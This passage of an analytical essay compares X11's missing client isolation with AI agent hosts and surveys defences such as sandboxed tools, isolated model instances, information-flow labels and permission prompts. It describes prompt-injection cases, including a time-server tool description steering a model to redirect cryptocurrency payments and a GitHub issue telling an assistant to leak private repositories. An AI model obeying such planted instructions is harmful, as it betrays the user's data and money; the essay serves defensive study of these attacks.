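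None of these studies followed people using agents for their own work. A useful estimate would need records of which tools people had installed and what data each tool received. It would also need a way to find leaks that nobody noticed, such as a travel company learning the €1,200 limit and quoting €1,190.

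## Does the X11 argument carry over to AI agents?

The history of X11 suggests an argument about AI agents with four premises:

1. In X11, any client the server admitted could read from the other clients and interfere with them.
2. Agent hosts give the components they admit a similar reach.
3. Legitimate X programs came to depend on this reach, so later limits broke them.
4. The same dependence is forming around AI tools.

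Therefore, agent hosts should isolate components by default while the tools are still new, and let a trusted intermediary grant exceptions, each for one purpose.

This version of the argument combines the history of X11 with research on agents, and does not appear in any of the works on either subject.

The first premise is safe to accept, since even X11's defenders agreed with it and argued only that it mattered little. The other three need closer examination, and the conclusion also depends on an unstated claim that isolation would prevent the harm people fear.

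### Do components have the same reach?

The second premise fits plugins that run inside the host almost exactly, and may understate their access. An X client can only send requests to the server, whereas a native OpenClaw plugin runs inside the gateway. The X11 equivalent would be code loaded into the X server itself, which could see every key press without registering to receive them.

Skills can have a similar reach if they include programs. Pirch and colleagues wrote a skill that tried to read another skill's private log file. It succeeded on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and the test didn't apply to IronClaw.

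A tool on a separate MCP server has less access, because the host's own clients maintain security boundaries between servers, according to Model Context Protocol. An X client can register for another client's key presses, but a tool on a separate server usually has to get the model to pass on another tool's data. That often works, as the tests with companion tools showed, but the result depends on the model.

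The July 2026 version of MCP may put more into the shared context. Previously, a shop's server could recognise a returning session by an identifier in the connection, which the model never saw. Now a server that needs to remember a shopping basket gives the model an identifier for it, called a handle, to include in later calls. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this as often more powerful than the old method, because the model can combine handles from several tools.

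But another tool might persuade the model to reveal a handle, which could do harm if the shop doesn't check who is presenting it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examined public MCP servers and found that many reuse an earlier authorization without tying it to a particular caller, so some shops may not check.

The second premise may also become more accurate over time. Pirch and colleagues observe that agents increasingly connect to tools directly instead of through MCP, so a host loses a single place where it could enforce its rules.

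### Did dependence make X11 impossible to restrict?

Limits on X clients broke programs, though Wiggins had expected little trouble because he thought that applications, with a few exceptions, rarely used each other's resources. He was right about most requests, but a program can send thousands of acceptable requests and still crash when the server refuses one.

X11 had policy modules, so an administrator could have restricted clients without replacing the whole system. This narrows the third premise to the claim that dependence made restrictions unpopular, not technically impossible.

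In the OSNews comments, Alfman argued for permission checks, and LeFantome replied that programs would still break. Both are partly right. With a permission check, an approved screenshot tool could have kept working unchanged, but an unapproved one would have failed, and its user would have had to work out why. Programs broke under the SECURITY extension partly because they had no way to request the one extra permission they needed, so the third premise supports mediated exceptions at least as strongly as it supports starting early.

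Alfman also wrote that the threat "was never actually that big a problem". The well-known cases of X11 spying, such as Garrett's teddy bear, were demonstrations rather than crimes. LeFantome answered that people bank in graphical programs, some of which are hard to inspect. He often ran Microsoft's Edge browser, which comes without source code and sometimes uses so much memory and processing power that he wouldn't notice if it were also recording his screen.

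The lack of reported thefts suggests that X11 spying was rare, but only weakly, because a victim might never find out how a password leaked. If spying was rare, Linux users may have lost little by waiting decades for isolation, and X11's history would be a poor reason for agent developers to hurry.

However, agents have attracted malicious components much faster. According to Pirch and colleagues, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal had documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills within about three months of OpenClaw's release. By May, OpenClaw also had more than 100 published vulnerabilities, 5 of them critical. The vulnerabilities alone don't show that anyone attempted an attack, but the malicious skills show that people were already trying.

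### Is the same dependence forming around AI tools?

AI tools are spreading. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported a fourfold increase that year in monthly downloads of MCP development kits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agent permissions, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

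Growth alone doesn't show that tools depend on reaching each other. An X screenshot program contains code that requests the contents of other windows, and it fails if the server refuses. A travel tool on an MCP server normally contains no code that reads the user's calendar. Instead, the user relies on the model to combine the travel tool with the calendar. If the host prevented this, the travel tool would keep running, but the assistant would book worse flights or ask more questions.

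This makes the fourth premise weaker for separate services than for plugins and skills, whose code may rely directly on the host's files or memory. It also makes the dependence harder to see, because a host that restricted its tools might just get a reputation for being less helpful, rather than the bug reports about crashes that a distribution got when it restricted X clients.

The record of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also complicates the premise. Its maintainers write of such a widely adopted protocol, in the principles they use to judge proposals, "Removing from it is nearly impossible." But the July 2026 version removed features that many servers used. The maintainers called it the largest revision since launch and wrote of the breaking changes, "We don't intend for that to be the norm."

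Delimarsky (2026), in *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, pointed out that this principle offered no way to remove a feature even when removal is justified. His policy, which MCP adopted, requires at least twelve months between marking a feature for removal and removing it. The maintainers can shorten this to 90 days if the feature poses an active security risk that they can't fix in place.

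| Feature | What happened | Why removal was manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Sending several requests as one batch | Added in March 2025, removed that June | It had existed for one release |
| Sessions and the opening exchange between client and server | Removed in July 2026 | Handles and self-contained requests replaced them |
| Sampling, by which a server asks the host to run the language model | Marked for removal in July 2026 | Few hosts supported it |
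| An "allServers" setting in sampling, which asks for context from every connected server | Discouraged from November 2025, marked for removal in July 2026 | It will go no later than sampling |

The "allServers" setting is the closest of these to X11's lack of client isolation, because it lets one server request material that came from the others. Its retirement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that a popular feature would be retired too, since sampling was retired partly because of low adoption, according to Model Context Protocol.

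The other breaking changes mostly concerned how clients and servers communicate. None of the changes listed by Model Context Protocol restricts what one tool can obtain from another through the model. Developers also had help with the transition, since the Python development kit can still run in a mode that behaves exactly as it did before 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*.

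So MCP could still make a coordinated breaking change 20 months after its release, whereas X11 was nine years old when it got even an optional security extension. But MCP has not yet removed anything that many popular tools need. The maintainers' warning is therefore a prediction of how disruptive such a removal would be, and X11's history makes it believable.

Isolation may not require an incompatible change to the protocol, because the host controls what goes into the context and which calls are carried out. The maker of a popular host could change its defaults alone, whereas X11 needed toolkits, applications and distributions to cooperate. Users who miss the old behaviour could still push the maker to change it back.

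Another of MCP's principles could discourage isolation. The maintainers avoid adding permanent features to compensate for weaknesses that may soon disappear as models improve. If prompt injection is such a weakness, and models will learn to ignore malicious text and keep secrets, elaborate barriers between tools might be wasted effort. But if it persists, waiting for better models would repeat X11's mistake of not isolating clients.

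### Blocking reads doesn't stop steering

An X server passes on key presses and pictures without interpreting them. If a user types a command to delete a folder, the server only delivers the letters to the terminal. A language model, however, interprets all the text in its context and may act on any of it.

Even if the host in the Lisbon example sent the travel company only the cities, the dates and the traveller's name, the company's replies would still go to the model. The company could put a false note to AI assistants in the listing for an expensive hotel, saying the cheaper hotels nearby had closed, and the model might book the expensive one. The company would have steered the booking without reading anything private.

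David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. An employer asks a model whether candidates' CVs meet its requirements, and one CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate for an interview. He contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input such as a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the form's contents to the database separately from their own command, so the database never treats the contents as instructions.

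Models have no equivalent separation. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and David C says it makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Developers can label outside text or train a model to give it less weight, which makes attacks harder but does not enforce a boundary. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is.

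X11's fake events are easier to deal with than the hotel listing. Wiggins noted that clients can detect them, though he didn't assume they would. The server can also refuse to deliver them while letting the sender draw its windows as usual. A host can't block the lie in the hotel listing this way, because the text that steers the model also contains the price the user wants.

Steering an assistant through the text it reads is a problem of integrity as well as confidentiality, because it concerns what is allowed to influence the assistant's decisions. Wayland protects a terminal's integrity by passing on key presses only from the keyboard or an approved program. An assistant can't limit its input this way and still read hotel listings, because their text comes from sources nobody has approved.

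### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, about a mishap at the computing company Tymshare.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that recorded statistics in a file in the company's own directory, so Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

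The compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy explains why the obvious fixes failed. The compiler couldn't reject every output file outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to put output elsewhere. Blocking the billing file by name wasn't enough either, because its directory held other sensitive files and might gain more.

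Tymshare's rules for opening files became steadily more complicated. Each new permission created security holes in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, he needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". This happened about a decade before X11, so the trouble described in the third premise isn't peculiar to X11.

Hardy's solution was the capability, which both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it and so could not supply one.

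In the X11 attack Kahn imagined, fake mouse clicks control a mail reader, which makes it a confused deputy. Stealing keystrokes involves no deputy, because the X server gives them to other clients by design.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) calls an agent a confused deputy if it accesses a resource for a user when the agent has permission to access it but the user does not. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to see the salary database asks a company's agent for everyone's pay, and the agent looks it up with its own permissions. The agent can avoid this by acting only with the employee's permissions.

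That remedy doesn't help with the trip to Lisbon. The user is entitled to read their own calendar and book their own hotel, so every action passes the test. The travel company has no authority over the user's decisions, but its text reaches the model along with the user's request. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content from a tool borrowing the user's authority. They propose that the host check both who delegated authority to whom and where the content behind each proposed action came from. An X server can identify the client behind each request, but a model's tool call may draw on a dozen pieces of text.

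Capabilities could still limit the damage. A host might let the assistant read only the calendar entries for 3 to 8 May and spend no more than €1,200. A steered assistant could then book the wrong hotel but couldn't empty the user's bank account. The host couldn't tell from the capability whether the assistant chose the hotel because of the user's wishes or the false listing.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" for this reason. He recommends limiting what it can do with safeguards that don't rely on a model, and not using one where the remaining risk is unacceptable. He quotes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should fall to that person's level. If the host applied this rule strictly to the trip, an assistant that had read the conference's invitation could no longer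 open the calendar or book a flight. The rule is safe, but the host would need a way to extract the dates from the email without letting its author influence what the assistant does next.

### Natural language and automatic cooperation

*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) identifies two differences between systems built on language models and earlier platforms. In the newer systems, tools interact with each other and with the system in natural language rather than through precisely defined interfaces, and they do so extensively and automatically.

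The first difference makes isolation harder to enforce. Wiggins could go through X11's requests one at a time, but nobody can go through every sentence a tool might return. A filter might block one wording of an attack and miss another.

The second difference makes isolation harder on users. Most X programs work normally without touching each other's windows, so users lose little from isolating them. Wu and colleagues argue that AI tools often need information about each other, along with the user's earlier conversations and data the user provided for other purposes. Otherwise, the user has to repeat everything and loses much of the benefit of having an assistant.

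Exceptions would therefore be common. A desktop user might approve a few screenshots a week, while an assistant might move data between tools several times in one task. Pirch and colleagues warn that users tire of approving requests and tend to grant overly broad access, which malicious skills can exploit. If a host showed a dialog like Wayland's screenshot prompt for every transfer, its users would probably learn to click "Allow" out of habit.

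This counts against the version of the conclusion in which isolation is the norm and exceptions are rare, but not against limits on sharing in general. A host could let dates pass from mail to travel without asking the user, and ask only before sharing medical or financial details.

### Three hard cases

The first case compares copy and paste with a model's summary. When a user pastes text from one X program into another, a trusted intermediary could treat the key press as permission for that one transfer.

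A summary has no such boundaries. It may combine ten emails, leave out the names and add a conclusion. If an assistant tells a travel tool, "Any flight after 6 pm on 7 May", it reveals that the traveller is busy that afternoon without quoting the hospital appointment. A user could approve the sentence without realising what it implies. A summary can also repeat a false claim from one of the emails without the clues about who wrote it.

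Summaries can also protect people. Pirch and colleagues suggest that an agent summarise or clean up one tool's results before passing them to the next, and label each piece with its source. A summary limited to a date and a city is safer than the whole email because its format is narrow, whereas a freely written summary could contain almost anything.

The second case compares a window manager with an orchestrating agent, which divides a task among other agents and tools. Both need broad access to do their jobs. Wiggins chose to trust window managers completely, which was reasonable because a window manager runs fixed code. It may display a window's title, but it doesn't follow instructions written there.

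An orchestrating agent changes its plans based on its helpers' replies, so a malicious reply can lead it to use its broad access against the user. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a host should not inherently trust an orchestrator, and should check its proposed actions as it would any other agent's. Wayland made the window manager part of the trusted compositor. Doing the same with an orchestrating model would give the most trusted position to the component that is easiest to steer. It would be better to keep authority in the host's ordinary code and let the model only propose actions.

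In the third case, both tools are benign. Wu and colleagues imagine a user who has installed one app to help write fiction and another to diagnose symptoms. The first instructs the model to be imaginative, and the second to be objective. If both instructions are in the context, the model might invent a symptom or write a dull story.

X11 has conflicts between non-malicious programs too. If two clients request the same global shortcut, the server predictably grants it to the first and returns an error to the second. But a model has no fixed rule for combining instructions such as "be imaginative" and "be objective", so the result may vary from one question to the next.

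Isolation helps if the host loads each app's instructions only when the user needs that app. But a novelist who wants a medically accurate account of a character's illness might need both a fiction-writing app and a medical app. The user or the host then has to decide which app's instructions apply to which part of the work, and read permissions can't settle that.

### Browsers, phones and operating systems

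Other precedents are better than X11 for some purposes. Wu and colleagues compare AI tools with websites and phone apps, and Pirch and colleagues compare an agent with a whole operating system.

| Precedent | How isolation developed | Main difference from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | Rules between sites first, then sandboxes and separate processes | Sites cooperate through defined interfaces |
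| Phones | Separate apps, with permissions for sensitive features | An app's functions are mostly fixed |
| Operating systems | Separate memory for each process, after people began sharing computers | The processor can keep data from running as instructions |
| X11 | An optional division into two classes, then a replacement system | The server doesn't act on the content it delivers |

Browsers are an encouraging example because they added strong isolation to a platform already in use. Websites grew from simple documents into complicated applications. Browser makers first introduced access rules such as the same-origin policy, which restricts how one site can use another's data. When those rules proved inadequate, they added sandboxes and separate processes. Chrome's Site Isolation is a recent example.

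By the time browsers adopted separate processes, websites had long had to work within the same-origin policy, so developers already expected limits. The late arrival of separate processes therefore doesn't clearly refute the claim that isolation has to come early. The browser's history suggests setting the rule early and strengthening its enforcement later. X11 had no such rule for its ordinary clients.

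Phones show that a platform that isolates its apps can still support many useful ones. Pirch and colleagues explain that an app declares the permissions it needs, and the user must grant them before the app can, for example, use the camera. They recommend something similar for agents, so that a weather skill couldn't read private email. But a skill is harder to judge than a phone app because it only describes how to reach a goal, and the model may use different tools for the same skill depending on the conversation.

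In the operating-system comparison, the language model is the untrusted user and the host software is the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to everything else. Tools are the requests that programs make to the kernel, skills are programs, and the context is memory. When a user runs several ordinary programs in sequence, each has its own memory and they exchange results only through explicit channels, but an agent's tools are not separated in this way.

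Pirch and colleagues tested this comparison with 16 attacks on four agents. All 16 worked on OpenClaw and seven worked on IronClaw. None of the agents could prevent one user from extracting another's data, or stop unauthorised messages to outsiders. Proper sandboxing blocked the attacks it was meant to block, but small mistakes let some through. This is good evidence that ordinary security engineering would help, whether or not prompt injection is solved.

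The mapping is weakest for the model's context. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and prevent it from being executed. Pirch and colleagues acknowledge that current models can't reliably distinguish data from instructions, so they want checks outside the model.

Browsers and operating systems are better guides than X11 for designing an isolated agent host, because they have working mechanisms to copy. X11 is more useful for understanding how restrictions can exist for decades and go largely unused. That didn't happen with Chrome or the iPhone, because their makers controlled the defaults and kept the restrictions on.

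X11 also resembles an agent host in how much its users want programs to act on one another. Most websites work without seeing the site in the next tab, but window managers, screen readers and automation tools need access to other programs, and an assistant that books travel around a calendar needs access to the calendar. The slow arrival of Wayland's portals shows how much work it takes to restore that access after removing it.

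## Designs that isolate AI tools from one another

Researchers have proposed limits on AI tools at four points: when a tool connects to the host, when its program opens a file or contacts another computer, when its text enters a model's context, and when the model puts data into a tool call. A host could combine these limits, because each misses some problems that another can prevent.

### Deciding which tools may connect

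*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% included instructions to run code straight from GitHub without checking whether anyone had altered it.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a stricter procedure, which Metere's company, Enclawed, includes in its agent software. Before using a server, the host downloads a signed document that gives the server's operator and the highest level of data sensitivity the server is allowed to handle. The host checks the signature against a list of keys it already trusts and confirms that the signer has the authority to vouch for that level. It refuses the server if the level is too low for the task.

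The host keeps a list of permitted tools for each server it admits and blocks calls to any other tool before they reach the network. In Metere's main example, an assistant can search a Gmail account and write drafts but can't call a tool that deletes everything, even if the server offers one and a prompt injection leads the model to request it.

In one test, a language model generated 27,025 different disguised tool names, and the host refused them all, as expected, because the check requires an exact match. A smaller set of tests was more useful because it exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which didn't check that a signed document belonged to the server presenting it.

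Google publishes no such document for its Gmail server, so Enclawed uses its own signed add-on to attest to the connection. Metere wants MCP's maintainers to adopt a standard format, because otherwise a signature is useful only to hosts that have already agreed on how to read it.

Maloyan and Namiot designed AttestMCP, an extension to MCP in which companies such as Anthropic would issue certificates stating what each server may do. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry of verified agents and tools. Both sides of a connection would prove their identity, and every later operation would carry details of who had authorised it.

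Verified identities would make impostors easier to catch. But like X11's cookies, they wouldn't stop a genuine supplier, such as the travel company in the Lisbon example, from requesting the user's other appointments.

### Limiting what a tool's program can reach

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to restrict local MCP servers, which often run with all the user's rights. The method is modelled on Android's permissions.

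In AgentBound, each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or making network connections. The user approves particular folders and web addresses. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, a closed-off environment that provides only the approved access. The server's code doesn't have to change.

Bühler and colleagues had language models draft the manifests for 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of the drafts to the servers' developers, and about three quarters never replied. Of the rest, 17 accepted the draft, 4 rejected it and 4 were still discussing it. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is the 17 accepted drafts out of the 21 that were either accepted or rejected.

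According to the drafts, about 83% of the servers need outgoing network access and 74% need to read files, so at least 57% need both. A server with both could send the user's files to its supplier. The specific folders and addresses a server is allowed to access therefore matter more than the general permissions to read files and use the network.

AgentBound stopped nine attacks that needed files, commands or addresses outside the approved ones. One map server, for example, secretly tried to contact a computer other than the one it was supposed to use, and the container blocked the connection. The containers added a few tenths of a second to a server's startup time and less than a millisecond to a typical operation.

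AgentBound couldn't stop an attack by a server that tells the time. The server's tool description instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool. The time server didn't open any forbidden files, and the payment tool did only what it was allowed to do. Like IronClaw's sandbox, AgentBound limits what a tool's program can do, but not what the model puts into a call.

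### A separate model for each app

IsolateGPT, designed by Wu and colleagues, gives each app its own instance of the language model so that one app's text doesn't enter another's context. A trusted intermediary called the hub connects the apps to the user and to each other, much as desktop portals do for programs under Wayland.

A request that needs two apps goes through these steps:

1. The user's request goes to the hub. A planning model there chooses a main app and any others that may have to help, based on the request, earlier conversations and the apps' descriptions.
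2. The hub starts a "spoke" for the main app, a separate process with its own model and memory. With the user's permission, the hub gives it the request and the data it needs.
3. The spoke's model plans the work. If it needs help, it requests a function, such as scheduling a meeting, without learning which app will provide it.
4. The hub replies with the required format for the request and the answer.
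5. The spoke sends a request in that format. The hub shows it to the user, with a warning if the hub's own plan didn't include this exchange, and passes it on if the user agrees.
6. The second app's spoke does the work and sends back an answer, which also needs the user's agreement.

Ordinary code, not a model, delivers these messages and discards any in the wrong format. Such code could also check a date or a whole number without the user's help, but the user has to judge free text.

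Wu and colleagues assume that the language model and the system hosting it are neither compromised nor malicious, although a prompt injection can still mislead the model. They also assume that someone has vetted the app descriptions the hub's planner reads. An attacker who tampered with the model itself would affect every spoke that uses it, and possibly the hub's planner.

For comparison, IsolateGPT's developers built a similar system without isolation and ran 1,598 attacks on both, using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, which always included a warning, and the rest failed. As many as 7.6% might have succeeded if the user approved every request, but none would have if the user refused every flagged one.

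One IsolateGPT case study resembles the Lisbon trip. A user told a medical app about recent heart surgery and later booked a flight. Without isolation, the model passed this information to the flight app, because the app's description invited the model to share any personal information it had recorded. IsolateGPT asked for permission first. When the tester refused, the flight app didn't receive even the user's name, so the user would have had to enter everything again.

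IsolateGPT did as well as the unisolated system on the three benchmarks that involved apps, with 100%, 100% and 95% of final answers correct. On a fourth benchmark, without apps, the difference was negligible. But these tests required few of the judgements a personal assistant has to make. In one, the model typed text using 26 apps, one for each letter.

Isolation added less than 30% to the response time for 78 of the 103 queries, and 42 of the 103 needed no app. Queries that needed several apps took about twice as long on average with isolation. When apps had to work together, for example, the average rose from 25 to 49 seconds. The researchers granted all permissions automatically in these tests, so the times don't include a person reading the dialogs. IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run on a sample of the queries.

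### Three levels of isolation

Maloyan and Namiot measured what a host gains and loses by restricting data flow between MCP servers. They used 847 attack scenarios, five MCP servers and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Data passing between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, as in MCP by default | 61.3% | 94.2% |
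| Only with the user's approval | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Requiring approval lowered attack success by 29.6 percentage points and task completion by 6.8. Blocking all transfers lowered attack success by a further 23.0 points and task completion by a further 25.6. Attack success therefore fell by more than four points for each point of task completion lost when approval was required, but by less than one point when a total block replaced approval.

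For their approval result, Maloyan and Namiot assumed that users would read the requests carefully, but they warn that real users may click "Allow" out of habit. If users approved everything, the requests would protect them little better than MCP's default.

The paper is inconsistent about AttestMCP, its own extension. By default, AttestMCP requires the user's approval for transfers between servers, which corresponds to 31.7% in the table. Elsewhere the paper says AttestMCP reduces attacks across servers to 8.7%, the figure for blocking every transfer. AttestMCP also signs messages and labels their origin, which might account for part of the difference, but the paper doesn't explain why AttestMCP's figure is identical to the one for blocking every transfer.

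A written instruction to the model was a weak substitute. When the researchers told it never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, attacks across servers still succeeded 47.2% of the time.

With one malicious server, the attack success rate also rose with the total number of servers, from 58.4% with two to 78.3% with five. Similarly, adding untrusted X clients increases the number of unprotected pairs among them.

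The exact rates may not apply to the models of late 2026, since leak rates in SafeClawArena varied widely between models. The baseline is also odd, because the same attacks across servers succeeded only 19.7% of the time when the researchers connected the tools without MCP, even though a direct call also puts a tool's result in the model's context. The general pattern, that stricter isolation blocks more attacks but also more useful work, is easier to trust than the percentages.

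### Labelling data

Information-flow control records where data came from and restricts where it may go. A calendar entry might be labeled as readable only by the user, and a hotel listing's contents might be labeled as untrusted. Ordinary code checks these labels before the host carries out a call, so the decision to allow the call doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

Researchers at Microsoft built a system of this kind called FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe. Each piece of data has one label for confidentiality and another for integrity. The confidentiality label can be a set of permitted readers. If a context contains *n* pieces of data with reader sets *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, then anything the model writes from it has the readers

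*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ,

which means only those allowed to read every piece. Suppose the user and their manager may both read an email, but only the user may read the calendar. Once both are in the context, only the user may read what the model writes next. A call to the travel company would then fail the check, even if it contained nothing but the conference dates.

FIDES reduces this problem by keeping some tool results out of the main model's context. It stores a result in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool. If the main model needs a fact from the text, a second model reads the text and answers in a fixed format, such as a date or yes/no. The second model has no tools, so a prompt injection in the text can't make it send anything.

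Some tasks need this second model and others don't. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response work regardless of what the tools' data contain. If *T*(*d*) is the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data are *d*, the condition is that

⋂ *T*(*d*) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection covers all possible *d*. Telling a colleague that the user will be away from 3 to 8 May meets this condition. Booking a flight around the calendar doesn't, because the right flight depends on what is in the calendar. A model that could only pass variables along without learning anything about their contents could not book the trip.

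With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks and attacks for agents. When policies were enforced and both agents used GPT-4o, FIDES also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent. With OpenAI's o1, it completed 16% more. The basic agent reads untrusted text directly into its context, and the policy then blocks many of its later actions. With the policy checks off, FIDES did 6.3% worse than the basic agent, and practical attacks got through.

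However, Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so their guarantee doesn't cover the malicious companion tools that Li and colleagues tested. Those tools relied on their descriptions to get the model to call them.

CaMeL, a related system, separates the control of an agent's steps from the data those steps handle and restricts how outside data can influence the agent, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). Ntousakis (2026) writes in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a Brown University master's thesis, that CaMeL applies its rules with a custom Python interpreter.

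Ntousakis proposes a simpler design for MCP called SAMOS, which labels tools instead of individual pieces of data. A developer or administrator gives each tool one high or low confidentiality label for what it reads and another for where it writes. All calls go through a gateway, which keeps a label for the whole session and updates it after each call.

The thesis applies SAMOS to an attack on GitHub's MCP server. A stranger posts an issue in a user's public project, with instructions for the assistant to copy information from the user's private projects into a public file. Once the assistant reads the issue, the gateway marks the session as low and refuses access to anything private. This blocks the attack, but the user also can't ask the assistant to fix the public project using notes from a private one. Ntousakis suggests that future versions could handle such work with a second agent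 in a separate session.

SAMOS requires someone to label every tool by hand, and it assumes that the tools are trustworthy. Its labels are also coarse. If the calendar tool is labeled high, conference dates and hospital appointments are both treated as high.

Work on more precise methods continued in autumn 2026. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies information-flow control to privacy leaks from agents, while *PACE* (2026) combines limited permissions with records of where data came from. Speed has been one obstacle to practical use, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, found that existing methods add substantial delays. It also noted that agent defences often ask a person to decide when an action would break the rules, so even labelled data may not eliminate permission prompts.

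### The Lisbon trip in four arrangements

Suppose the travel tool's description includes a request for the user's other appointments, and one of the tool's hotel listings contains a false claim that the cheaper hotels nearby have closed. Nobody has tested this trip, so the outcomes below are inferred from the rules of each arrangement. The arrangement with two trust classes is modelled on X11's SECURITY extension and treats mail and calendar as trusted tools and travel as untrusted.

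| Arrangement | What it blocks | What it permits | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared context | Nothing, unless the model refuses | The dates, the appointment and the €1,200 limit can all reach the travel company | Nothing |
| Two trust classes | All mail and calendar data on its way to the travel tool | Mail and calendar can share everything, and so can any two untrusted tools | The user has to enter the dates by hand |
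| Separate contexts with a mediator | Any transfer the user refuses | Any transfer the user approves, including the appointment | Little, but the user has to answer many prompts |
| Labelled data | The appointment and the limit, if their labels are correct | The dates, if the policy allows their release in a fixed format | The booking, if the policy forbids acting on untrusted listings |

Two trust classes work badly here for the same reason that copy and paste failed between trusted and untrusted X clients. The rule treats the item the user wants to share the same as everything else in the trusted class. If the host made the travel tool trusted so that it could receive the dates, the tool could also receive the appointment.

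The mediator can make that distinction, but it relies on the user to do so. In IsolateGPT, the user must consent at three points in an exchange between two apps, unless they have given a longer-lasting permission. If the travel app needs both mail and calendar, the user must give six approvals, plus a seventh for the booking. How much the travel app learns also depends on the formats in which the other apps can return data. A calendar app that can only return a list of events, rather than answer "free" or "busy", would expose the hospital appointment.

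Labelled data requires less attention from the user during the task, but someone has to write a suitable policy beforehand. The policy could let the travel company see dates but not event titles. Even then, the requested flight times could hint at the appointment.

The false hotel listing remains a problem in all four arrangements, because the assistant has to read the listings to choose a hotel. Separate contexts can keep the lie from influencing the mail app, and labels can prevent it from triggering an email. The host could refuse every booking based on an untrusted listing, but then the assistant couldn't book any hotel. The host could instead show the user the choice before paying, but that helps only if the user knows or checks that the cheaper hotels are open.

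### Do people read permission prompts?

A permission prompt can show which tool the assistant is about to call and what it will send, but showing what the call will lead to is much harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, for example, that approving the run of an installation script means approving whatever code the script contains.

That study examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, in 31 the approval prompt had not given enough information, and some involved both. According to the study, people turned approvals off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

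Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly described clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on reviewing details because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved it more often and scrutinized it less over time. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such submissions. This is weaker evidence about permission prompts, since reviewing code is a related but different task, and approval could also have risen because the code improved.

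*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking for permission. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested.

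One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven unrequested actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent |
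|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model refers some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules did worst because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the prompts appeared, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. These percentages aren't entirely comparable, because "never" rules had already removed some of the actions that people disliked most. But the group that set rules also let more unrequested actions through overall.

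The sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so weeks of answering prompts can't explain these results. Even the most careful group let through about 40% of the actions nobody had requested. Many of these actions probably looked helpful, as would a travel tool's request to check for clashes with other appointments. But the assistant was simulated, and people might be more careful with their own money and messages.

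### Permission for one task

A host can prompt the user less often by reusing an earlier answer, but it has to decide which later requests that answer covers. According to Yan, ConLeash, the system presented in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only for a particular tool and within set limits on the tool's inputs. For the Lisbon trip, such an approval might cover flight searches from Dublin to Lisbon between 3 and 8 May. A search that included a note about other appointments would need a new approval.

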